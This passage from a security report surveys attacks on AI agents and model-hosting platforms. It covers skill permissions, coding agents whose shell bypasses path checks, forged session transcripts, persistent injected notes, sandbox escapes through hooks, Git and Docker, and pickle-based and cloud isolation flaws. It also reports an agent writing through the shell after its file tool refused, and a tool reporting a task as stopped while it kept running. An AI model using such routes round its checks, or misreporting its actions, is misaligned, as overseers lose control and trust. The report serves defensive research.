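The cross-user attacks matter only when someone besides the owner can reach the assistant, because they need a second user to ask for the secret. Owners do connect these assistants to channels that other people use, and OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, added shared cloud sessions. Those sessions have no network or file-system boundaries, and the sandbox is still off by default. The same release included the Trail of Bits fixes, so it addressed individual bugs but left the default design open.

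The team's conclusion is fairly optimistic. Sandboxing and filters on outside contact are ready to use, and each of the four assistants already had some protections the others lacked, so combining them would improve security without new research. Separating the text that different users, tools and skills put into the model's input would take more work, because operating systems offer a design to follow but no ready-made component to reuse.

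### Why phone permissions don't carry over easily

The format for skills has a field in which the author can list tools. Pandey and colleagues explain that in at least one major agent, the listed tools run without the user's approval and every other tool remains available. The field therefore lets a skill's author approve actions on the user's behalf, rather than limiting the skill as a phone app's declared permissions would.

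Few developers fill in the permissions list for their skills. Of the 6,061 listings whose settings the researchers could read, 770 declared anything, and 457 of those (59%) listed less than the package appeared able to do. Older studies of Android apps and browser extensions found that developers requested more permissions than they needed. Enforcement probably explains the difference. An Android app can't use a permission it didn't request, so developers request extra ones to be safe, while a skill works just as well with an empty list.

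Half of the 6,309 skill listings showed evidence that they could run shell commands, and 13% could reach credentials. Pandey and colleagues found 628 with all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". Most of these skills are probably benign. Among the listings with the highest exposure, four in five showed no sign of malicious intent, and the researchers found no missed threats when they read the full text of 140 listings rated harmless. But an attacker could still exploit a benign skill with broad access by planting instructions in a document it reads.

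The German-funded team suggests that skills declare the access they need and that the runtime enforce the declaration at every tool call. A weather skill would then have no access to email or stored keys. This limit would have stopped one of the February skills described in *ASTELD*, a weather assistant that stole keys from OpenClaw's settings file.

Shell access is hard to control with permissions because it covers reading files, contacting servers and starting other programs. A user who grants it has granted nearly everything, and half the skills in the marketplace may need it. A useful permission would have to name the particular folders and network destinations the shell can access, and a sandbox would have to enforce those limits.

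The runtime also has to know which skill is making a request. As with Copilot's emails, it can't reliably tell when two skills' instructions are in the same model input, so a malicious skill could instruct the model to use the other skill's access. The team suggests running each skill with a fresh input that contains only the data it needs. That is much closer to how a phone works, but it hampers skills that rely on combining what the assistant already knows.

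Someone still has to approve the permissions, and the team warns of approval fatigue, a problem phone makers know well. People who see the same question often enough start to accept without reading it, and many grant more than an app needs. Malicious skills can exploit this by asking when the user wants the task finished. The February campaign relied on a related habit, since people who install technical software are used to pasting set-up commands into a terminal.

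Frequent scanner warnings lose their effect in the same way. NVIDIA's scanner advises against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues checked. Following that advice means giving up almost half of them, while ignoring a warning usually does no harm and makes the user quicker to ignore the next. The practitioners whose advice Akhond and colleagues collected recommended combining human approval with measures that don't depend on anyone's attention, such as isolation, network restrictions and narrower access. If those measures are in place first, the assistant can ask for approval only for the few actions that would exceed their limits, and the owner is more likely to read each request.

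## Permissions on the host machine: three coding agents tested as operating systems

The tests of OpenClaw and its three rivals left out coding agents, which run on a developer's own machine, where source code, passwords and keys to cloud services often sit in one home directory. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Some of their checks covered one tool but not another. This bears on the fifth assumption, that a check binds the whole process, whichever route it takes.

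### Privilege rings

A processor runs every instruction at some level of privilege. Engineers draw the levels as concentric rings, with ring 0 in the middle. On an ordinary PC, the kernel runs in ring 0, where it can access any memory or device, and programs run in ring 3. To open a file, a program must make a system call to the kernel. The processor enforces the rings, so a program can't gain kernel privileges by rewriting its own code.

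Li and colleagues argue that an agent has no equivalent of ring 3. The developer's instructions, the user's request, a web page and a downloaded skill all enter the same model. By default, the agent runtime then carries out the model's output with the full authority of the person who started it, so text from a stranger's web page can lead to the same actions as the user's request.

"Ring 0" is an analogy here. A coding agent runs as an ordinary ring 3 program, and the kernel still stops it from reading another user's files. That protects little on a developer's laptop, where nearly everything an attacker wants belongs to one user. Approval prompts and sandboxes reduce the authority of the agent as a whole, but they don't create a lower privilege level inside it for text from a web page.

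### When an agent counts as an operating system

Li and colleagues count an agent as an operating system if it meets three criteria:

- **It shares out resources.** It divides the host's processes, files, network connections and memory among several activities, such as the main task, background jobs and sub-agents (further agents that it starts to do part of a job).
- **It controls access.** Tasks, sub-agents and skills reach those resources only through tool calls, much as programs reach the kernel through system calls.
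- **It keeps state between sessions.** Saved notes, settings and schedules shape what it does later.

Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI meet all of these criteria, as do OpenHands and AutoGPT, two open-source agents that Li and colleagues surveyed. A plain chatbot meets none of them, but a web browser would probably qualify. Including browsers doesn't weaken the argument much, since browser makers had to build protections inside the browser for similar reasons.

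Li and colleagues compare the model to a processor, which executes any instruction it receives, and they study the software around the model. The OpenClaw team had earlier compared the model to an untrusted user.

### A checklist of 116 mechanisms

Li and colleagues used standard operating-system textbooks to list 116 mechanisms in 19 subsystems, including processes, files, networking and the system clock. They looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in the agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature, then recorded a verdict on each. This approach can reveal protections that agents never had, which surveys of agent security tend to miss because they usually start from known attacks or from the parts of an agent.

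| Verdict | Count | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 11 | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | Reading a file |
| Degraded | 26 | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | A path check in one tool |
| Missing | 65 | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task |
| Changed | 14 | Exists, but behaves differently | Resuming a session, which restores its text and not its running state |

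They consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict because the system looks protected.

The paper has a fifth verdict, "novel", for problems with no precedent in operating systems. It applies to nine entries, which are included in the 116 counted under the other four verdicts. In the full table of mechanisms, six of the nine are also marked missing, two changed and one degraded. For example, the entry for tokens is marked missing because the agents set no limit on token use, and novel because tokens cost money, so an attacker can run up a bill by making an agent waste them.

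The 65 missing entries include five that only refer the reader to another part of the table. Without them, the share of missing mechanisms falls from 56% to 54% (60 of 111). Other mechanisms counted as missing, such as disk quotas, exist in the host's operating system. An administrator can apply these to the agent as a whole, but the agent cannot apply them to one of its own tasks.

Agents have some counterpart to most of an operating system's functions, but not to most of its protections. Only four of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections: separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes, and hooks, which are commands that the owner attaches to events such as a tool call. All four act at the boundary between the agent and its host.

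### Thirteen experiments

Documentation may mention a check without making clear whether code enforces it or the model is only instructed to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore ran thirteen experiments, covering 25 of the mechanisms. They fixed the version of each agent and started every run in a fresh container with no route to the internet. Each agent ran without its interactive interface and received its task on the command line. After each run, the researchers examined the container's processes and files and the session data the agent had saved.

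The tests used two main kinds of run. In a scripted run, a short program replaced the model and issued the agent's own tool calls. If the action went through, nothing in the runtime would have stopped any model from doing the same. In a real-model run, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol received the task and chose the tools itself, which showed whether the action happened in practice.

The researchers repeated each real-model test five times, which is a small number. If something happens in all *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval they used is *n* / (*n* + 1.96²). For five runs that gives

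5 / (5 + 3.84) = 0.57,

so five out of five is compatible with behaviour that occurs only 57% of the time. Li and colleagues accordingly report that they saw no exception in five runs, and not that a result always holds.

They also ignored the tools' own reports of success. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent had refused to run.

Of the 25 verdicts, 16 matched the earlier analysis and seven gained detail. The other two changed from missing to degraded. One concerned the identifiers agents give to running tasks, and the other the labels that show which agent sent a message.

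### A blocked write that succeeds through the shell

Each agent has a workspace, usually the project folder. In the central experiment, the agent tried to write a harmless marker file outside it.

To use the file tool, the model supplies a path and some text. Gemini CLI's runtime resolves the path to its actual location, including any `..` segments and symbolic links (files that point to another location). It blocks the write if that location is outside the workspace.

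With the shell tool, the model supplies a command, for example `echo test > ../marker.txt`. The runtime passes the command to the shell, which opens the file. The kernel checks only whether the *user* has permission to write there. The user does, so the write succeeds.

With the real model, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had refused with an error. This needed no attacker or prompt injection.

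The result is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests because it depends on the agents' permission modes. In scripted runs, shell commands reached outside the workspace under all three agents in bypass mode, which turns off the usual approvals. Users who choose this mode have asked for fewer checks. But Gemini CLI's file tool still enforces its path check in bypass mode, so users could wrongly believe that the agent can't leave the workspace.

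Codex CLI and Claude Code blocked the write in their stricter modes. Claude Code asks the user for approval, while Codex CLI uses a kernel sandbox. The sandbox restricts the process and any shell it starts, so the same limit applies whichever route the process takes to the file. Android's checks also work this way, as the fifth assumption requires.

Inspecting a shell command's text is a poor way to enforce permissions. A rule that blocks `rm`, the standard command for deleting files, doesn't block a line of Python that deletes the same file.

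### Network access, secrets and sub-agents

Network access had the same gap. Claude Code and Gemini CLI each have a web-fetching tool that checks whether an address belongs to an internal machine. Such machines often accept requests from anyone who can reach them, and some cloud servers can get credentials from an internal address. In scripted runs, however, a shell command reached an internal machine under all three agents.

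With the real model, Codex CLI reached the internal machine in five of five runs, Gemini CLI in one, and Claude Code in none. Claude Code didn't reach it because the model never tried, not because it was blocked. All three agents used the same model, so the difference probably came from their instructions and tools. Codex CLI has no page-fetching tool, so the shell is the obvious way to fetch a page.

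Developers often keep secrets such as access keys in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Under all three agents, one process could also read the variables of another process belonging to the same user. When the researchers asked the model to read such a secret, it printed the value in all five runs with Codex CLI and in four of five with Claude Code. With Gemini CLI, the model masked the value every time, although the runtime did not require this.

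Sub-agents could write outside the workspace if and only if the agent that started them could. This held in all 45 runs (three agents, three permission modes and five repetitions of each combination). Least privilege would require narrower permissions, since a sub-agent that only looks up documentation doesn't need to write files.

When a sub-agent finishes, the runtime passes its report to the parent agent with a label naming the sender. Li and colleagues had the sub-agent write a false label into its report. Claude Code rewrote the false label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the report in a format that separated the false label from the real one. Codex CLI passed the report on unchanged, so the parent's model had no way to tell the two labels apart. The test didn't measure whether the forgery changed what the parent did.

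Stopping a task was unreliable as well. Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped the right process, and Gemini CLI had no stop tool. An emergency plan that relied on Claude Code's report could leave a harmful program running.

Where an agent used a model to approve its actions, the action was blocked if the model failed, but the model's input included text that the agent controlled.

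### Notes and saved sessions

A coding agent's long-term memory is often a set of text files. All three agents loaded whatever they had written in a project's notes into the model's input at the next session, and they loaded notes from the user's general file in every project. None of them required anyone to review a note or recorded where its contents came from.

This can make a single prompt injection persist across sessions. For example, hidden text on a web page could make the agent save a note, which it loads a week later as its own instructions. Deleting the note doesn't fully remove the injection, because the saved transcript of the earlier session still contains the text.

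The transcript is also an entry point. When a user resumes a session, the runtime reads the transcript back into the model's input. Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved transcripts, and all three agents loaded it as a message from the user in 24 of 24 runs, because they check a record's format but not who wrote it. Control runs confirmed that the agents ignore badly formatted records. An earlier attempt had failed for this reason, and the researchers could easily have mistaken that failure for a security check.

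A forged transcript record reaches the model as the user's own words, so it doesn't have to get past whatever training the model has had to distrust emails, as a hostile email would. The attacker first needs permission to change the user's files, which is why Li and colleagues don't class the behaviour as an exploit. But the agent often has that permission. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts, so an injected instruction in one session could in principle make the agent forge the user's requests for the next.

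Investigators also use the transcript as a record of what the agent did, so a rewritten transcript could hide the attack that led to the rewriting.

Resuming a session did not restore its permission mode, so one that once ran in bypass mode doesn't automatically regain those rights. Claude Code did keep a scheduled task across the restart, but the task didn't run during the 200 seconds the researchers watched for it.

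Li and colleagues want runtimes to verify a transcript before loading it and to ask again before restoring a schedule. They also want notes to include their source and apply only to the relevant task. Digital signatures could help detect forged records, but only if the agent can't read the signing key. Given the results above, an environment variable would be a bad place to store it. Li and colleagues also recommend recording actions in an append-only log outside the agent.

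### Time supplied by a tool

Starting from a textbook list drew attention to the clock, which existing surveys of agent security have no category for. A program on an ordinary computer can read the time from the kernel but normally can't change it. An agent's model gets the date as text, in its instructions or from a tool. A false date could lead it to accept an expired certificate or deploy software during a change freeze, a period when the company forbids updates.

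The researchers first put a false date in a note. This changed no decision in 30 runs, because the model ran the `date` command and got the correct date. They then had a tool return a false time, and the model accepted it in all 15 runs. Li and colleagues don't regard this as an urgent threat. It is probably most serious for an agent without a shell, which may have no other way to check the time.

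The model's behaviour made up for a missing control in the tests with a dated note, and again when files changed while the agent was working on them. Scripted runs showed that most of the write tools would overwrite someone else's newer edit, but the real model preserved the edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by rereading the file first. A different model might not preserve such edits.

### How much the map and the experiments establish

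Li and colleagues assigned 84 of the map's 116 verdicts by reasoning from product documentation and design, without an experiment or a published measurement. "Missing" means that they found no counterpart, which doesn't prove that none exists. They estimate that at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing if the untested verdicts changed as often as the tested ones. Two of the 25 tested verdicts changed, or 8%. At that rate, about seven of the 84 would change, which would reduce the number of missing mechanisms from 65 to 58, exactly half of 116. But they chose the 25 because documentation couldn't settle them, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

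The real-model runs are also limited as evidence about the products because they all used one model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. People normally run Claude Code with Anthropic's models and Gemini CLI with Google's. The scripted runs involve no model, so they are stronger evidence of what each runtime will block, at least for the versions tested and without the interactive interface.

The study reports no attack success rates. It shows that some boundaries are absent or easy to bypass, but an attacker would still need a way to make the model act against its user.

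### Files that a trusted program runs later

A sandbox can confine an agent's process and still fail to protect the machine. In July 2026, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published seven findings about coding tools. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes flaws in Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cursor (a code editor built around an agent) and Antigravity (Google's agent-based editor). In most cases the agent stayed in its sandbox and wrote only where it had permission, but a trusted program outside the sandbox then acted on what it had written.

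*The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) explains one of the Cursor flaws in detail. Cursor accepted hook settings in Claude Code's format, so a project folder could contain a `.claude` settings file naming a command to run whenever the agent finished its turn. The sandboxed agent could create that file. When the turn ended, Cursor's hook software read the file and ran the command outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions and without asking for approval.

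Cohen used a command that opened the calculator. If the agent had tried to open it directly, the request would have gone through the sandbox and its approval rules. Cohen thinks developers tend to protect a product's own settings folder and overlook the formats it borrows from other products. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

The full set, with the responses that Pillar reported and that Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, compiled in December, looks like this:

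| Product | What the agent wrote or contacted | What acted outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook settings in Claude Code's format | Cursor's hook software | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A folder for the version-control program Git, under an unusual name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The project's copy of the Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
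| Codex CLI | A Git setting, written with a pre-approved `git show` command | Git, at the next `git diff` | Fixed in 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a bounty |
| Antigravity | A task set to run when the project opens | The editor's task runner | Downgraded by Google |
| Codex CLI, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The container service Docker | Docker's background program | Cursor fixed it; OpenAI called it informational; the Gemini CLI team pointed to its documentation |
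| Antigravity | The Mac's application launcher | A shell that the launcher started | Downgraded by Google |

The Codex CLI flaw resembles the one in Claude Code's list of harmless commands. `git show` normally displays a past change, so Codex CLI let the agent run it without approval. With certain arguments it can also write a file, which a rule based on the command's name did not catch.

In the last two rows, the agent didn't need to leave a file for another program. Docker's background program has wide access to the host and takes requests from local programs. A sandboxed agent that couldn't open the user's home directory could use Docker as a confused deputy by asking it to start a container that included the directory. On the Mac, Antigravity's sandbox blocked only listed operations, which didn't include starting a program through the launcher.

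Cohen and colleagues list the Docker problem as fixed, but Miner's breakdown shows that only Cursor changed its product. Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, because the user must first trust a project that contains hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either issue.

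Google's point about the difficulty is fair. In the hook demonstration, Cohen gave the agent its instructions directly, so he showed what happens once an agent obeys but didn't measure how often hidden text would make it obey. He argues that the same instructions could sit in a project's README file, which agents often read first. Developers often open strangers' projects, and given the published attacks on Copilot and other assistants, it is reasonable to expect some hidden instructions to work. Pillar has a commercial interest in the problem, but the vendors' fixes and advisories support most of its findings.

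### Everything that reads the agent's output

A check tied to the process is usually enough on a phone because other apps seldom run the files an app leaves behind. On a developer's machine, many programs do run such files, including editors, test runners and version-control tools. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that the researchers concluded a sandbox protects the machine only while all the software outside it also treats the agent's files as untrusted.

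The fifth assumption therefore has to cover more than the process. A threat model should identify the mechanism that enforces each limit on a coding agent and whether that mechanism also covers the shell and any sub-agents. It should also list the programs that read from each place the agent can write, and the authority those programs have. That list should include the agent's own next session, which loads the notes and the transcript, and any parent agent that reads a sub-agent's report.

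The dangerous files are hard to list. Miner points out that more files can start a program as coding tools adopt one another's formats, and that nobody keeps a complete list. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval whenever an agent creates or changes something that will run automatically. They also suggest recording whether the user, the downloaded project or the agent created each file. Both measures depend on someone recognising which files matter.

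Their suggestion to run helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent is more robust. If Cursor's hook software had run inside the sandbox, the hostile command would have had no extra access, whatever the settings file was called. But some helpers need access that the sandbox removes. A Git extension, for instance, may use the developer's keys to publish code.

A coding agent's main output is also code, which the developer will eventually run. If the project's tests run outside the sandbox, an agent following an injected instruction can put a hostile command in that code, and the developer will run it with full authority by starting the tests. This attack requires no hook or unusual Git folder.

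## Shared infrastructure: platforms that run customers' models

A hostile program on a developer's laptop mainly endangers that developer. On a platform that hosts models for thousands of customers, it may run on a machine that also holds other companies' data. The sixth assumption, that customers upload data and not programs, fails for model hosting because a model file can contain a program.

### Model files that run code

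A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training, plus a description of how to combine them, but loading one can also run code. Python programmers have long saved models with pickle, a standard module that stores objects and rebuilds them later. A pickle file can name functions to call during the rebuilding, so whoever made the file can run code on any machine that loads it. The code runs before the machine can check what it has loaded.

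*AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter of the online security course *Attacking Cloud Service Providers*, ranks model formats by how directly they act as programs. At one end are whole container images, which some platforms accept and run. At the safe end is safetensors, a format developed in response to pickle's dangers, which stores only the model's numbers. Training jobs and notebooks run customers' code by design. A notebook is a web page where the customer types Python for the provider's server to run. On Google's Vertex AI, anyone with permission to create a custom training job can in effect run any program inside a project that Google owns.

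A platform can't easily ban pickle, because many legitimate models use it. Hugging Face scans uploaded pickle files and labels the dangerous ones, but when Wiz examined the site in 2024, Hugging Face would still run a model it had labelled dangerous.

### Containers, virtual machines and graphics processors

A container is a group of processes that the host's kernel separates from other processes, with its own view of files and the network. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the hardware between virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the kernel in a virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor to reach another tenant.

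Graphics processors (GPUs) make isolation harder. They are expensive, so providers want tenants to share them, and a container can use one only through the host's driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit sets up this access with a helper program that runs on the host with administrator rights before the container starts. CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in which the helper accepted settings from the customer's container image, one of which could make it load code from that image and run it as administrator on the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 by no longer passing these settings to the helper.

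Many providers were slow to install the fix. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 32 clusters from 25 AI cloud companies between April and July 2026. The test image still escaped its container at several providers. The host in those cases was itself a virtual machine, and the testers didn't try to break out of it. They concluded that platforms relying only on containers are much less secure than those that put each container inside a virtual machine.

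### Hugging Face and Replicate

In 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, researchers at Wiz uploaded an altered copy of the language model GPT-2 to the site and ran it in the site's preview service. Loading the file gave them control of a container in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run containers together. From the container they could query the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its credentials. They used the host machine's identity to read secrets that could have led to other customers' models.

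Wiz found another route in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for hosting customers' applications. Code that a customer ran while building an application could reach an internal registry and overwrite other customers' application images. Wiz recommended blocking containers from the metadata service and requiring logins even on internal registries. Hugging Face says it has resolved all the issues related to the exploit.

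Replicate, another hosting company, had locked its containers down more tightly, but *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes how Wiz reached other customers' data without escaping its container. The container shared a network connection point with a process that had already logged in to the queue holding every customer's requests and results. By inserting commands into that process's connection, the researchers could read other customers' prompts and change the answers. Replicate has since fixed the flaw.

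### A hijacked upload on Google's Vertex AI

Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a 2026 attack that required no access to the victim's account. It exploited the Python library that Google's customers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The library copies the model to a storage bucket, a named container for files, and Google's service collects it from there. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the library built a predictable name from the customer's project ID and region. Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so anyone who predicted the name could claim it before the customer did.

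The attack crossed four boundaries:

1. **From the customer to storage.** The attacker created the bucket in their own project and opened it to any Google Cloud account. The library checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, and sent the customer's model there.
2. **From storage to Google's service.** The service read the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload. An automatic function in the attacker's project had replaced it after 1.4 seconds.
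3. **From file to program.** When the customer deployed the model, the serving container loaded the replacement pickle file and ran the attacker's code.
4. **From the container to other resources.** The code obtained the credentials of the account running the container. Those credentials gave access to model files from other deployments, internal logs, and the names of tables in the customer's database.

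The attacker needed to know the victim's project ID, which is often public, and the victim's default bucket couldn't already exist in that region. The first three steps crossed from one customer's account into another's deployment. In the last step, Unit 42 read models only from other deployments in the same Google-managed project in its test environment, and didn't show theft from an unrelated company.

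Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March. Google's first fix, on 31 March, added a random string to the bucket name. Its second, on 15 April, made the library check who owns the bucket. Both fixes protect the upload but don't make pickle safe or reduce the serving account's permissions, so an attacker who found another way to replace a model could still use the last two steps.

### Leaks without an attacker

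Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, the model GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's Workers AI service gave some customers text from other customers' requests. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) counts 155 affected responses. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had caused the leak deliberately.

The text leaked through the key-value cache, which stores values computed from the prompt so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. On Cloudflare's system, one group of GPUs filled the cache and another read it to generate the answer. To save time, the software overwrote old cache pages without clearing them first.

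Cloudflare had configured the model to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, although the cache had room for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the mismatch but expected SGLang, the open-source software running the model, to reject longer prompts with an error. SGLang rejected them internally but replaced each with a one-token placeholder and continued processing. The first group of GPUs then wrote one cache page, and the second read all the pages reserved for the full prompt, most of which still held other people's data. The customer received a fluent answer and no error.

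Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) attributes the leak to a configuration mismatch combined with an SGLang bug. Cloudflare's tests had checked status codes and speed but not the content of the answers. SGLang's developers have since released fixes and a checksum for the transferred cache. The checksum is off by default because it slows the system down.

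Giving each customer a virtual machine would have prevented this leak only if each customer also had a separate copy of the model. Sharing one copy is much cheaper, but then ordinary application code has to keep the customers' data apart.

Storage can leak in a similar way. In September, Cloudflare (2026) disclosed that its Containers service could expose data left on disk by earlier workloads.

### Assuming that some accounts are hostile

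An attacker can get onto a hosting platform by registering as a customer, without stealing anyone's login. Praetorian's *Beyond Prompt Injection* describes a test of a machine-learning platform where anyone could open a trial account. The testers deployed a model that fetched code from an address in the request and ran it, which looked like normal use. From the model's container, they could reach the provider's internal services and databases.

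Praetorian advises providers to "assume all users are adversaries", meaning they should design isolation expecting some percentage of accounts to be used for attacks. Customers' containers should therefore have no route to internal systems by default, and the provider should approve and monitor each exception. Checking customers' identities may deter some attackers, but it doesn't help when someone takes over an honest customer's account.

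The same rule applies to systems that customers can only view. At one provider, Nanos and colleagues found that the monitoring dashboard hid other tenants' data, but its access key could be used to read everything. They could see usage data from banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency.

Some servers that pass from one customer to the next have network cards with their own processor and operating system. These cards often enforce the separation between tenants. Reinstalling the server's software doesn't change the software on the card. If a customer can tamper with the card, the changes remain when the next customer arrives, so the provider has to reinstall the card's software too.

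### Who would steal model weights

For the owner of a proprietary model, the weights may be the most valuable files on the platform. A competitor who steals them gets the model without paying to train it. A criminal or a foreign government can run it without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* adds that an attacker can rehearse prompt injections on a stolen copy without hitting rate limits or setting off alarms.

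*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) also counts the intermediate values a model computes and the updates made during training as parts of this asset. An attacker might steal any of these through a break-in, an employee, a compromised supplier or misconfigured storage permissions. An attacker can also approximate a model by querying it many times. OWASP treats this separately because the queries use the service as intended, so better server security won't stop them.

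ModeLeak, an earlier Vertex AI finding by Unit 42, involved storage permissions. Google's console disabled the export button for large language models, but a service account could read the storage that held the adapter, a small set of extra weights produced by fine-tuning. According to Attacking Cloud Service Providers, an attacker who ran code under that account could copy the adapter, which is the part that makes a customer's model distinctive.

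*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the standard work on protecting weights. It lists 38 attack routes and defines five security levels according to which attackers each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
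| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND asks laboratories to keep copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access, and prepare for dishonest employees. It also recommends hiring outside testers and protecting the weights in use as well as in storage. It expected the highest security level to take years and to require help from governments.

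Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limit works because weights are large. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, and at one megabyte per second, copying them out would take

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB/s = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

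Limiting the speed of outbound data gives defenders time to notice the theft of a large model. Sending a terabyte through the DNS channel in ChatGPT's sandbox, at 125 bytes per lookup, would take eight billion lookups. But an attacker could copy out a 100-megabyte adapter in under two minutes at the same speed limit, so this defence works better for a laboratory's own large models than for its customers' fine-tuned ones.

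Leading laboratories also rent computers from the kind of company that Nanos and colleagues tested. To protect themselves, they typically rent whole machines and limit the cloud operator to read-only access to its own systems. Few customers who send prompts to a hosted model can negotiate these terms.

### The operator as a possible adversary

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the model has to process the prompt unencrypted, so whoever controls the server can read it. Most services protect against this only by contract.

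*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test of AI providers' promises about customer data by the security company Dragos. Between July and November, Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing unique web addresses and decoy credentials. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos reported evidence that intruders had broken into providers and that companies selling model access through marketplaces had accessed prompts without authorisation. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) reports that several providers weren't honouring promises to keep no data, and that the marketplace OpenRouter removed 125 services that had advertised such a promise.

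Apple designed Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone, so that users wouldn't have to rely on such a promise. Its *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) counts Apple's own staff among the possible adversaries, so administrators must have no way around the privacy protections, even during an outage. The threat model also includes attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain or get into a data centre. Because some of these attacks may succeed, Apple requires that anyone seeking a particular person's data would have to attempt a broad compromise of the whole system.

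The phone checks a server before sending it anything:

1. Each server produces an attestation, a statement signed with a key in its hardware that identifies the software it is running. The attestation also vouches for the server's encryption key.
2. The phone compares the software's fingerprint with a public log of every approved release. Apple can add to the log but can't quietly remove or change an entry, and outside researchers can inspect the software it lists.
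3. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. The machines that route the request can't.
4. The server answers and deletes the data.

A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. The user still has to trust Apple's chips and the process that gives the chips their keys. Apple could in principle publish a malicious release, but it would have to record the release in a log that anyone can read.

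Other providers build similar services from confidential-computing hardware made by Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the server's owner can't read, and signs attestations for customers. In 2025, several research groups broke this protection on Intel and AMD processors with cheap devices placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, did so on current DDR5 servers with equipment costing under $1,000.

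That attack worked because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. The researchers could watch for repeated patterns to work out secret values and recover the key that signs attestations. An attacker with that key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers also used forged attestations to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, since a customer checks the GPU and the processor together.

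Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this sort from their threat models. That is reasonable if the customer is worried about other tenants or a remote intruder, but much less so if the customer distrusts the data centre's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. The published attacks didn't target Apple's chips. Apple also inspects its servers before and after delivery, but this reduces only the risk from people outside Apple's control.

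NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a November 2026 intrusion that needed no physical access. The intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's servers, and for a day could have watched customers' requests there, including those in confidential mode. An attestation identifies the software that started, but it can't show that the software has no exploitable flaws. NEAR AI's approved software presumably contained the flaw. A design that relies on attestation therefore still needs a small trusted computing base, even though modern inference engines are large.

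### What ordinary cloud security covers

Cloud companies have run strangers' programs for two decades, and most of the fixes for these failures were standard practice before anyone hosted a language model. They include separate virtual machines for each tenant, narrow service accounts, logins on internal systems, ownership checks on storage, and wiping disks between customers. OWASP also treats break-ins to AI systems as conventional attacks, some of which have AI-specific consequences. A provider that drops the sixth assumption can start from these practices.

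A platform that runs customers' models has to treat model files as programs, so it must load pickle files only inside an isolated environment with no useful credentials, even when a scanner finds nothing wrong. Weights need their own limits on copying, and customers need to know whether the operator can read their prompts.

The inference engine needs separate attention because it mixes customers' data inside one process, where a cloud provider's usual boundaries don't apply. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues advise developers to write down and justify their security assumptions about components from other suppliers. An engineer could easily have tested Cloudflare's assumption that SGLang would return an error by filling the cache with requests containing a marker word, sending an overlong prompt from another account, and searching the answer for the marker.

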